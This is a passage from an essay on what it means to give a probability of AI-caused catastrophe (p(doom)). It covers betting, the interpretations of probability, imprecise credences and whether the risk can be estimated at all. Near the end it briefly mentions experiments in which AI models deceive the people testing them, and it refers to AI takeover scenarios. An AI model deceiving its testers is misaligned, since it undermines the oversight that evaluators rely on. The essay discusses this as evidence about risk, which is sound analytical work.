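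The reply works only if the two halves should add up to the whole, so it doesn't satisfy anyone who rejected that assumption about the bets. By its standard, people are also incoherent if they don't know enough mathematics. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may sensibly be less than certain of it, even though it is a necessary truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that incoherence is a defect in how a person evaluates her options, provided that we idealize the link between her beliefs and her choices. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects all arguments of this kind, which judge beliefs by the choices that follow from them.

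Who is right about the Dutch book argument matters little for p(doom), because almost nobody defends incoherent probabilities, such as a higher probability of extinction by 2036 than by 2100. People disagree about which of many coherent probabilities to adopt, and the Dutch book argument doesn't help them choose.

### Bets on the end of the world

Defining a credence by a betting price is a problem when the event is extinction. A ticket that pays $100 if AI kills everyone is worthless, because the winner can't collect. Someone who puts the probability at 90% should pay nothing for it, and so should someone who puts it at 0.01%, so we can't infer either person's credence from the price. Cosmos Institute makes the related complaint that bookmakers and insurers lose money when their odds are wrong, but there is no market where people lose money for a wrong p(doom).

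The usual workaround is for the optimist to pay first. The pessimist receives $100 now, spends it while she can, and repays a larger sum R if the world is still here at the deadline. She expects to have to repay only with probability 1 – p, so she breaks even when (1 – p) × R = 100, or

R = 100 / (1 – p)

With a p(doom) of 10%, the break-even repayment is $111.11. Over ten years, that is the same as interest of about 1.1% a year.

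| p(doom) within ten years | Break-even repayment on $100 | As interest per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $101.01 | 0.1% |
| 10% | $111.11 | 1.1% |
| 50% | $200 | 7.2% |
| 90% | $1,000 | 25.9% |

Putting the chance that humanity won't survive the decade at 10% rather than 1% raises the interest rate a person would accept on a loan by only one percentage point. People accept far bigger differences for ordinary reasons, such as wanting a car this year. The formula also assumes that people value a dollar today and a dollar in ten years equally if the world survives, and most people don't. If an acquaintance agrees to borrow $100 at 3%, she may be worried about AI or she may just be short of cash.

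The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky made a real bet of this kind in January 2017. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) sets out the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that doesn't share human aims ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are "still running around on the surface of the Earth". He would therefore win even after an AI takeover that left survivors, an outcome Christiano would have included in his 46%.

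The p(doom) at which Yudkowsky breaks even depends on the interest rate he would have accepted on an ordinary loan, because he had the use of the $100 for nearly 13 years. If we ignore interest, he breaks even on repaying $200 at a p(doom) of 50%. If he would have agreed to pay 2% a year above inflation in a perfectly safe world, he would have repaid $129, so he breaks even on $200 at about 35%. If he would have agreed to pay 5.5%, he breaks even at zero. Caplan calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. He thought it highly unlikely that they would rise that far, though vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

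Anyone who can borrow elsewhere at less than 5.5% above inflation would do better to take that loan, whether his p(doom) is 1% or 99%, because a bank can't collect after the end of the world either. Yudkowsky also had another motive. The terms required Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, to mention in his announcement that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to end and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to prevent it. This was partly a joke, but we can't infer a person's credence from the terms he accepts if he is betting in order to lose.

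In 2026 Caplan repeated the bet with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns about the danger of AI. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that he paid $250 and will get back $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. Less than four years remained, so the interest comes to at least 19% a year. That rate is too high for an ordinary loan and does suggest that Colbourn is very worried. However, Colbourn had already made a larger bet with someone else, and in the discussion of it, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he called the signalling value "pretty important" and said a smaller amount wouldn't have had the same impact. If he was partly buying publicity, he may have accepted worse odds than his credence alone would justify.

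Caplan thinks that people who took their pessimism seriously would be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who gives 90% to doom by 2030. It has much less force against someone who gives it 10% over ten years. That person should be willing to pay about one extra percentage point of interest and still has a 90% chance of living to repay the debt, so few people in that position would change their plans.

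A bet works much better when there should be people left to settle it whichever side wins. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others agreed to the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), staking $60,000 that US output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't. MacAskill's side breaks even if the probability is 60/300, or 20%, so the bet suggests that his side puts it above 20% and Moll's side puts it below. The 20% threshold is imperfect, because MacAskill's side would collect its winnings in a much richer country, where an extra dollar may matter less to them. The bet also isn't a direct measure of p(doom), since someone can expect explosive growth and no catastrophe.

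An urn can measure someone's p(doom) better than a bet can if the draw decides humanity's fate instead of awarding a prize, because she doesn't have to collect any winnings. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls. Drawing a red ball brings the catastrophe, and drawing any other brings a future as good as the one she would expect if humanity got through safely. If her p(doom) is 10% and only 2 balls are red, she should choose the draw, because it is safer than carrying on. If 30 are red, she should refuse. Her p(doom) is the percentage of red balls at which she can't decide. Nobody can offer her this choice, so we learn only what she says she would do. Scoring rules, which grade a forecast once the outcome is known, can also elicit a credence, but they depend on someone being there to do the grading.

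### One event that happens once

Many people who hear "10%" reasonably take it as a claim about the world and not about the speaker, as it would be under two well-known accounts of probability.

Frequentists, among whom *Probability interpretations* (2020) lists John Venn, Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises, hold that a probability is a frequency in a long series of similar cases. For a strict frequentist, a single unrepeated event therefore has no probability of its own. Arbital's *Probability interpretations* gives the example of asking, in June 2016, how likely Hillary Clinton was to win that year's presidential election. A frequentist can't say anything rigorous about this, because that election would happen only once. The same is true of AI doom. We could treat it as one case in a series, such as a series of dangerous technologies, but then the probability would belong to the series,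 and someone would have to justify choosing that series.

The frequentist in the dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* is less interested in the probability of a claim than in how well a method of reaching conclusions performs over many uses. He could still ask how well people who make estimates in Hinton's way have done on other questions, rather than whether Hinton's 10% is correct. Good results on those questions might not carry over to AI doom.

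A propensity theorist, such as Karl Popper, takes probability to be a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a result, so a single event can have a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. A propensity theorist can say this about one atom even if it is the last radium atom in existence. Similarly, the world of 2026, with its laboratories, governments and partly understood AI systems, might have some definite tendency to end in catastrophe.

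We can't measure that tendency, though, and it is probably not what people are reporting. In Arbital's example, a prediction market has Clinton at 60% one week and 80% the next. Her real chance probably hasn't changed that fast. Mostly, people's knowledge has changed. Similarly, a researcher might be 90% sure that alignment is easy and 10% sure that it is practically impossible. Her p(doom) is then 10%, although she is sure that the actual chance of doom is close to either zero or 100%.

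### Can a coherent number be unreasonable?

People who treat probability as a degree of belief disagree about how far the evidence determines what that degree should be. Subjective Bayesians such as de Finetti and Savage accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians, of whom the physicist E. T. Jaynes is probably the best known, hold that each body of evidence supports one rational credence, so two people who know the same things should give the same number.

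Subjective Bayesians answer the worry that any probability is as good as any other by pointing out that people who begin far apart will end up close together if they see enough of the same evidence and agree on how to read it. Suppose one person begins at 1% and another at 90%, and they then see three independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. The first person's odds go from 1:99 to 1,000:99, or about 91%, and the second person reaches 99.99%. With AI, however, people don't agree on how to read evidence such as the attack on Hugging Face, so they could all follow Bayes' rule and stay as far apart as they began.

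Cosmos Institute argues that a p(doom) of 95% and one of 50% are both coherent, and that the subjective framework has no principled way to decide between them. That fairly describes strict subjectivism, but an objective Bayesian would reply that at least one of the people holding these views has misjudged the evidence. The objective Bayesian then has to say what the right number is and how to find it. One old method is to spread belief equally over the possibilities when nothing favours any of them. If the possibilities are "doom" and "no doom", doom gets 50%. If they are "extinction", "a takeover with survivors" and "neither", the first two count as doom and together get about 67%, so the answer depends on how the possibilities are listed. The frequentist in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* makes the same objection to priors in general, which he thinks contain many assumptions that the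 person choosing them never intended.

Many people take a position in between, on which evidence can make some credences unreasonable without picking out a single reasonable one. A doctor who gives every healthy patient with a cough a 90% chance of cancer has made an obvious mistake, even if her probabilities are consistent, but two careful doctors might still give the same patient 2% and 5%. Similarly, someone could call 0.01% or 99% for doom unreasonable and still accept that sensible people will give different estimates, perhaps from 3% to 30%. This view is attractive, but anyone who calls 0.01% unreasonable has to point to the evidence that rules it out, and people dispute whether the evidence about AI does so.

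### What the speaker is claiming

On the subjective account, someone who says "my p(doom) is 10%" is describing her own degree of belief. She would be as surprised by doom as by drawing one of the 10 red balls from the urn of 100. She is also committed to giving survival 90% and extinction by any earlier date no more than 10%. If she says she would refuse to let the urn decide humanity's fate even if it held only one red ball, that is a reason to doubt that she means 10%.

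Someone who gives a 10% chance of doom hasn't predicted that it will happen, so survival won't prove her wrong. Her number can still be informative, although Cosmos Institute concludes that it is empty because "a claim that can't be wrong about the world tells you nothing about it". When a doctor looks at a scan of a lump and says there is a 10% chance that it is malignant, she is also reporting a degree of belief, but her patient learns something about the lump because she would have given a different number if the scan had looked different. If she gave every patient 10% without looking at their scans, they would learn nothing about their lumps. Similarly, we can learn about the world from a p(doom) to the extent that it depends on evidence about AI, which we can't determine from the number alone.

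Often the speaker also means that the evidence supports a probability of about 10%. Other people can dispute this stronger claim by showing that she has overlooked some evidence or given some of it too much weight. Hinton must have meant something like this when he called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. A strict subjectivist could only have said that his own number was higher, unless he could show that someone who assumed 1% had been incoherent or had failed to update on what they knew.

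## Does every event have a probability, however little is known?

Jaynes held that the evidence determines a rational person's credence, and de Finetti that she may adopt any coherent one, but both assumed that she has one. On the strict Bayesian view, a rational person has exactly one credence for every proposition she can consider, however little she knows about it, whether it concerns rain tomorrow, the forged letter or AI killing everyone by 2036. She may be unsure what her credence is, and she may change it in an hour, but she still has one. If she says "I have no idea", she can only be describing how she arrived at it.

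### Comparing any two prospects

The strict view assumes that a rational person, given any two options, either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Philosophers call this condition completeness. Savage needed it to prove that a consistent person acts as if she had definite probabilities.

The urn of 100 balls, in which a red ball means catastrophe, measures a forecaster's p(doom) only if her preferences are complete enough that she switches from choosing the draw to refusing it at some definite number of red balls. If she would choose the draw with 2 red balls and refuse it with 31, but can't decide for any number from 3 to 30, then no single probability describes her view.

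She is undecided throughout that stretch, though a strict Bayesian might call her indifferent. If she were indifferent with 10 red balls, she would gladly choose the draw with 9, because it would be safer. But taking out one red ball, or even five, doesn't help her decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan on the difference. An indifferent person has concluded that two options are equally good, while an undecided person hasn't concluded anything. Kaplan thinks people should sometimes stay undecided, because someone with a complete set of preferences would not be "giving evidence its due".

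Some Bayesians reply that she must eventually act, and that her choice will reveal which option she prefers. The philosopher James Joyce objects that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a choice reveals what someone wants. A diner who orders the soup because the waiter is getting impatient may not have preferred it to the salad.

### Alexander's three coins

The blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%, defends the use of probabilities for such questions in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He asks for the probability of heads in three cases. The first is a fair coin. The second is a coin that we suspect is biased, though we don't know which way. The third is a process that may not be a coin, and could be a roulette wheel or an American presidential election. Somebody has sorted its outcomes into two groups,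 such as Democrats and Republicans, and arbitrarily labelled one "heads" without telling us which.

The answer is 50% each time, although we know a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the mystery process. Alexander concludes that a probability is "a description of the balance between different outcomes", not a measure of how much someone knows. He argues that ordinary words work the same way. He would answer "no" if someone asked him whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey blood does, although dozens of excellent studies support the first answer and his only evidence for the second is that nobody has ever suggested it. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence he has can ask. He accepts that people should hold their probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but he thinks they should still state them, because "5%" is clearer than "unlikely".

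Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani replied in the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* that it is "insane" to let 50% mean both "equally likely" and "I have no idea". *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* quotes an earlier, related complaint by the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who accused Bayesians of ignoring the difference between events that a mechanism makes equally probable and events that are equally probable only because of our ignorance. The difference matters in a drug trial. A doctor who knows nothing about her patients may think them all equally likely to recover. But if she gives the drug to the first fifty who arrive, and the healthiest patients happen to come early, the drug will look better than it is. Tossing a fair coin to decide whether each patient gets the drug makes such an imbalance unlikely.

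Alexander can accept all of this. A person's credence in one toss is only a small part of what she believes, and her other credences differ between the cases. For example, after seeing nine heads in a row, she should change her mind much more about the suspect coin than about the fair one.

His argument shows that the same number can go with very different amounts of knowledge, but not that every question has a number. The mystery process has a probability because we know its outcomes were labelled arbitrarily. Suppose it is an election that the Democrats have a 70% chance of winning. There is an even chance that "heads" means a Democratic win, so the probability of heads is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30%, or 50%. It would still be 50% if the Democrats had a 2% chance, or if nobody could say what their chance was. The labels "doom" and "survival" aren't arbitrary, so we can't get a probability of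 AI doom this way.

AI doom is more like a case without that symmetry, which the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) describes in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next item will be toothpaste? You have no statistics on what such people carry, and 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary.

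### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases in which people know the probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases in which they don't. A champagne maker whose bottles sometimes burst faces a risk. Roughly the same share bursts every year, so he can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a much larger factory faces uncertainty, because the decision is too unlike earlier ones for their success rate to give him a probability. Knight allowed that the manufacturer forms an estimate, and even that he has a view on how reliable it is, but denied that it has the same basis as the champagne maker's.

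That year John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability*. He thought that probability was a matter of logic, but that nobody could give "a numerical value" to the probability of every argument (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). In 1937 he wrote that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about things such as the price of copper or the rate of interest in twenty years, or when a new invention will become obsolete. He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had done the calculation.

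A strict Bayesian can use that last remark against him. If an investor behaves as if copper had a 30% chance of doubling in price, then 30% is her credence, whether or not it has a scientific basis. To answer this, Keynes's defenders need examples of reasonable people whose behaviour doesn't fit any probabilities.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, found some in 1961. His urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. You first choose between betting on red and betting on black, and then between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow".

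| Bet | Red ball (30) | Black ball (0–60) | Yellow ball (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most of the people whom Ellsberg asked preferred red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Both preferences seem sensible, because the bet on red wins for exactly 30 balls and the bet on "black or yellow" for exactly 60, while the number of winning balls for the other two is unknown. But no set of probabilities fits them. Someone who picks the bet more likely to win, and who prefers red to black, must think that

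P(red) > P(black)

If she also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", she must think that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Taking P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first preference.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, insisted that the choices he studied are "deliberate and orderly", even though Savage's theory forbids them. Some of the economists and statisticians he tested changed their answers after thinking about the contradiction, but others, including Savage himself, kept theirs.

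The economist Howard Raiffa, who had felt drawn to the same preferences but rejected them, replied with an argument that adds a coin toss. Suppose one plan is to bet on red if the coin lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. The other is to bet on black if it lands heads and on "red or yellow" if it lands tails. If you have the usual preferences, you should like the first plan better, because it gives you the bet you prefer however the coin lands. Yet the plans are equally good, because whatever colour is drawn, exactly one of the two bets in each plan pays, so each plan gives you a 50% chance of $100. Ellsberg answered that adding the coin changes the problem by removing the unknown odds that people objected to.

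The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, suggest that people make these choices because they treat the urn like a real bet from a stranger, who might have rigged it. A suspicious person avoids black in case the urn has few black balls, then avoids "red or yellow" in case it has few yellow ones. She can make the usual choices and still have ordinary probabilities. Some later experiments also found these choices to be less common than economists had thought. But a person who trusts the experimenter completely can still prefer the known odds, and it isn't obvious what she has done wrong.

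### Ranges in place of numbers

Imprecise probability replaces the single number with a set of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a person's state of belief to a committee. Every member has coherent, precise credences, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. In Ellsberg's case, every member gives red a probability of 1/3. Their probabilities for black range from 0 to 2/3, but they all give "black or yellow" a probability of 2/3, because those balls make up two-thirds of the urn. Each member updates on new evidence by Bayes' rule. For the bag with the jellyfish, Elga suggests a range of 10% to 80%.

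Defenders of ranges think that even a person with unlimited time and a perfect memory should have a range for the bag. Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence", and the statistician Peter Walley considers lack of information the most important source of imprecision. A strict Bayesian can also accept that people report ranges, but only as a sign that they haven't fully worked out their credences.

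The idea could make sense of Hinton's view of p(doom), that 10% is reasonable and 1% foolish even though nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Someone whose range runs from 5% to 40% could say all of this without contradicting herself. She considers doom less likely than heads on a fair coin, because her whole range is below 50%. But she doesn't consider it more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn where 10 of the 100 balls are red, because 10% falls within her range.

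A range can also result from precise opinions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will build superintelligence by 2040 and a 50% chance that nobody will have found a reliable way to align it by then, and she expects a catastrophe if both happen. If she has no idea how the two are related, she can infer only that the probability of both is between 10% and 50%. It can't be higher than 50%, because that is the probability of the less likely of the two. It can't be lower than 10%, because 60% and 50% add up to 110%, so the two must overlap by at least 10 percentage points. Multiplying would give 30%, but that assumes the two are independent, which they probably aren't. For example, a safety breakthrough might encourage companies to build superintelligence sooner.

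A forecaster who replaces 10% with a range because 10% is too exact has the same problem with the range's endpoints, since it is hard to justify 5% and 40% rather than 4% and 45%. Some philosophers therefore want ranges with vague edges. A wide range is also ambiguous, as Chugg and Masrani complained 50% was. It may mean that the forecaster has almost no evidence, or that she has two excellent sources that contradict each other.

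Aryeh Englander, who was writing his doctoral thesis on how to estimate p(doom), leaned towards another option in a comment on Gary Marcus's essay *p(doom)* (2023), which was to give a probability to each possible value of p(doom). He noted that other people preferred imprecise probabilities and that he wasn't yet sure of the pros and cons. On his approach, a forecaster might be 50% confident that the right figure is 1% and 50% confident that it is 19%. This gives a listener more information than a single number would, but it is still a precise view, because the two figures average 10% and she should act on that credence. A committee in Joyce's sense has no such average, because nobody has said how much weight each member deserves.

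### When learning widens the range

With imprecise probabilities, evidence can widen a range, though people usually expect it to narrow one. Philosophers call this widening dilation. Suppose you give a probability of 10% to 80% that the next object in the bag is toothpaste. A friend tosses a fair coin where you can't see it, looks into the bag, and tells you only whether the coin and the object "match". They match if the coin landed heads and the object is toothpaste, or if it landed tails and the object is something else.

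Before he speaks, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. Then he says that they match. A committee member who gives toothpaste 10% had given heads with toothpaste a probability of 5%, and tails with something else 45%. One of these must have happened, so she now gives heads 5/50, or 10%. A member who gives toothpaste 80% now gives heads 80%. Your credence in heads now ranges from 10% to 80%. If your friend had said that they don't match, it would range from 20% to 90%. You could have predicted a wide range whatever he said, so you might have preferred not to hear it. But it seems odd for a rational person to avoid free and truthful information.

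Defenders of imprecise probability reply that this is the right reaction to a strange piece of information. Once you know that the coin and the object match, heads and toothpaste are either both true or both false, so you can't be sure of the odds of one and unsure of the odds of the other. Your friend's remark is evidence for tails if toothpaste is unlikely and for heads if it is likely, and you don't know which it is. This explanation of the example seems right to me, but the strict Bayesian's is still simpler.

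In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele explore whether people could avoid dilation by updating differently or by ruling out the sets of probabilities that lead to it. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern argue that a much broader class of theories also allows rational people to become less opinionated as they gather evidence, so this isn't unique to imprecise probability. If they are right, a forecaster who studies AI for a year and ends up with a wider range for p(doom) hasn't necessarily wasted her time.

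### Two bets that guarantee five dollars

Elga's objection is about choices. Let H be any claim for which you have a range of 10% to 80%, such as that the next object will be toothpaste. He offers you two bets, one straight after the other, and tells you about both in advance:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

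If you accept both bets, you gain $5 whatever happens. You don't have to accept both, since someone nearly certain of H would do better with bet B alone. But refusing both is a mistake, because you give up a certain $5.

A person with a precise credence never makes this mistake. Bet A is favourable if her credence in H is below 60%, and bet B is favourable if it is above 40%, so she always wants at least one of them. Your range runs from below 40% to above 60%, so some members of your committee would take bet A and others wouldn't, and it seems you may refuse it. The same goes for bet B, and if you may refuse each bet, you may refuse both. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise credences. He doesn't claim that they all have the same ones, so his argument wouldn't settle whether 1% or 10% is the better p(doom).

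Elga also considers several rules that would keep you from refusing both bets. One is to bet as if your credence were the midpoint of your range, 45%. You would then have to value a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45, and evidence too poor to justify a credence of exactly 45% is also too poor to justify that price. Elga later accepted a correction from the philosopher Sarah Moss, who showed that someone following the midpoint rule can bet in ways that fit no precise credences. Under another rule, refusing bet A would narrow your range to 60–80%, so you would then accept bet B. Elga objects that this means changing your mind without any evidence, like becoming confident that it will rain because you have put on a raincoat.

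You could also decide, when you refuse bet A, to accept bet B. Elga answers that if you care only about money, your earlier refusal is irrelevant once he offers you bet B. You face the same possible gains and losses as someone who was never offered bet A, and that person may refuse bet B. This is the weakest part of his case, because many people think a rational person sticks to a sensible plan. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that someone with imprecise credences can choose reasonably.

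Another reply is to judge each option by the committee member who is most pessimistic about it. Sahlin and Weirich defend this rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*. Under the rule, you would refuse either bet if it were offered alone, since bet A has an expected loss of $5 if H is 80% likely, and bet B has an expected loss of $7.50 if H is 10% likely. But you know that both bets are coming. If you accept bet A, adding bet B will turn a possible loss into a certain gain of $5, so you will accept bet B too. If you refuse bet A, you will also refuse bet B and get nothing. You therefore accept both bets and gain $5. The rule's drawback is that it makes you value a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $10, and Elga objected to the midpoint rule for setting an exact price.

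Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, claims that Elga's argument fails if an imprecise credence is vague in the way the word "bald" is. One could then say that you should definitely accept at least one of the bets, because this is true for every probability in your range, but that it is vague which one. Levi, who worked on imprecise probability for decades, thought that a rational person may refuse both. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it.

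The dispute continues. In July 2026, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, an Effective Altruism Forum post named after Elga's paper, endorsed his conclusion. The post used it to dismiss the worry that altruists have no reason to prefer one action to another because they know so little about the distant effects of their actions.

### Numbers without data

Strict Bayesians and defenders of probability ranges both think that a person's beliefs about AI can have numbers attached. Masrani, a machine learning researcher, disagrees. He follows Karl Popper, who thought that knowledge grows when people propose explanations and criticize them. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he accepts Bayesian statistics, his own research area, as long as real or simulated data constrain the numbers. Without data, he thinks, a credence measures only how confident the speaker feels.

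Masrani's example is Ord's estimate, based on the views of experts, that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is also an expert and that the chance is 0.00001%, and someone in the audience then shouting that it is over a thousand times greater than one in two. That last figure is incoherent, since no probability can be above 100%. Masrani says nobody has learned anything from the exchange, because people have offered numbers instead of arguments, and anyone can defend any number this way.

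Alexander replies that a probability is the result of reasoning, not a substitute for it. He compares citing Bengio's p(doom) of 20% to citing climatologists' belief in global warming. The listener learns that a knowledgeable person has found certain arguments convincing, and she can go and read them. If critics object to calling the number a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way.

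He is right that Masrani's complaint isn't really about numbers. If Ord had written "AI will probably outperform us" and Masrani had answered "no, it almost certainly won't", they would have learned just as little from each other. But Masrani is right that the number is no better than the reasoning behind it, and people often repeat a p(doom) without the reasoning. Chugg and Masrani's show notes quote the forecaster Michael Story on a British government adviser who reported during the pandemic that some of the most useful material he received was explanations of what was going on, rather than forecasts. A minister who understands how a virus spreads can work out what to do about it, but she can't work that out from a percentage alone.

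Masrani also argues that nobody can forecast events that depend on future knowledge, even with probabilities. On this view, we can forecast the return of Halley's comet because nothing we learn will affect it, but we can't forecast superintelligence, which depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. This seems too strong, because a drug company choosing which research to fund has to judge which programme is more likely to find a treatment, although it can't know what its scientists will discover. Future discoveries are a good reason to be much less confident about AI than about comets, but they don't prevent us from having a view.

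They also disagree about whether people can make decisions without probabilities. Alexander imagines a president who learns that an alien spacecraft is about to land. If the president puts the military on alert but not the banana plantations, Alexander says, he must think the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani answers that the president only has to think of some options, criticize them and keep the one that survives. But the obvious criticism of alerting the plantations is that the aliens probably don't want bananas, which is a judgement of probability, though it doesn't need a percentage.

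### Rationality or notation

Some of these disagreements are only about how to represent ignorance. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and adds that she has little evidence and could easily move to 3% or 30%, while another gives a range of 3% to 30%. If they would support the same policies and respond to news the same way, they differ only in what they write down. Alexander and his critics also agree that we know more about a fair coin than about a mystery process. They disagree about whether the number should reflect this difference or the speaker should state it separately. Much of the argument over Knight's distinction is similar, since Knight accepted that people form estimates under uncertainty, and a strict Bayesian accepts that some estimates are better founded than others.

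Other disagreements are about what a rational person may do. A strict Bayesian thinks Savage made a mistake with Ellsberg's urn, but Ellsberg disagreed. Elga says nobody should refuse both of his bets, while Levi would allow it. Completeness, the requirement to have a preference between any two options, is also a question about rationality, because it forbids a person to remain undecided about AI and the urn even if her evidence is terrible. So is Masrani's disagreement with Ord over whether an expert's credence gives anyone else a reason to believe something. Masrani still thinks, like Ord, that the risks of unaligned AI call for action. He first decided to do nothing, but gave that up because of criticism from Yudkowsky, Alexander and others.

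Whichever side is right, nobody can infer that a risk is small, or that it is large, from the fact that we can't estimate it. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is often sceptical of claims about AI, wrote in 2023 that "Just because we can't estimate something well doesn't mean it can't kill us." He was responding to people who refused to discuss p(doom) because it can't be estimated. He doubted that humans would go extinct any time soon and wasn't defending a high number. Someone who argues for a low p(doom) needs evidence, such as Alexander's observation that most technologies don't destroy the world. Alexander adds that AI is probably more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, so counting technologies isn't enough to settle the question.

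## How should a lack of evidence shape the estimate?

In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander thinks that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. He expects most readers to object, and says they do so because they already know quite a lot. For instance, they know that the world "has gone eons without being destroyed", which should give them a low prior. His point about background knowledge is much more convincing than his claim that someone who knew nothing should say 50%.

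### Fifty percent of what?

The 50% comes from the principle of indifference, which assigns each possibility the same probability. This works well for dice, because the six faces are alike. With AI, the answer depends on how a person lists the outcomes. Splitting doom into extinction and a takeover with survivors raises its probability from 1/2 to 2/3, while instead splitting the no-doom outcome into "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes very little" lowers it to 1/3.

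Assigning 50% for lack of evidence also gives inconsistent probabilities when there are several dangers. Suppose someone knows nothing about AI, engineered viruses or nuclear weapons, and gives each a 50% chance of being the thing that ends humanity this century. Her probabilities add up to 150%, but the total cannot exceed 100% because at most one of the three can be the thing that ends humanity.

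Alexander doesn't rely on the 50%, since he attributes it only to an imaginary person and puts the actual risk at 20%. But it isn't obvious how he or anyone else could get a number like 20% from what people know, which is roughly that the world has survived so far and that some people have a story about how AI might end it.

### Past cases or a tested theory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of AI doom. They describe two solid ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count past cases, as a car insurer does with drivers in the same city, or she can work the probability out from a theory. Sherlock Holmes does the latter in one story when he says that the chance of catching a thief on a stakeout is exactly two-thirds.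 He has no record of similar stakeouts, but he knows that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them, and he can predict everything except which bust it is in.

Asteroid impacts are one of the few catastrophes for which we have both past cases and a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Physics and data from nuclear tests show roughly how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither past cases nor a theory. The main unknowns are whether anyone will develop superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it. The closest thing to a theory that they discuss is an estimate of the computing power AGI would need, which assumes that it would take about as many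 computations as a human brain. They consider this estimate much less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a subjective probability must come from past cases, a theory or some mixture of the two, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. They looked at the reasons that forecasters wrote down in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a large forecasting exercise held in 2022, and found mostly speculation that anyone might come up with. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

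*Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts arguments about AI risk by speaker, attributes to two speakers the stronger view that no probability is valid without earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, and object only that the evidence for this one is missing. People who take the danger seriously often concede that there is no standard way to calculate p(doom), as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI's dangers, does.

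But AI forecasters do have some partial evidence, such as experiments in which models deceive the people testing them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares these forecasters to the engineers who warned NASA in 1986 not to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and people who manage risks often have to rely on experts' rough judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers had more evidence than AI forecasters have, because hot gas had damaged the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights and they knew that rubber stiffens in the cold. Still, they had never seen a shuttle explode, and it would have been absurd to tell them to wait until one did.

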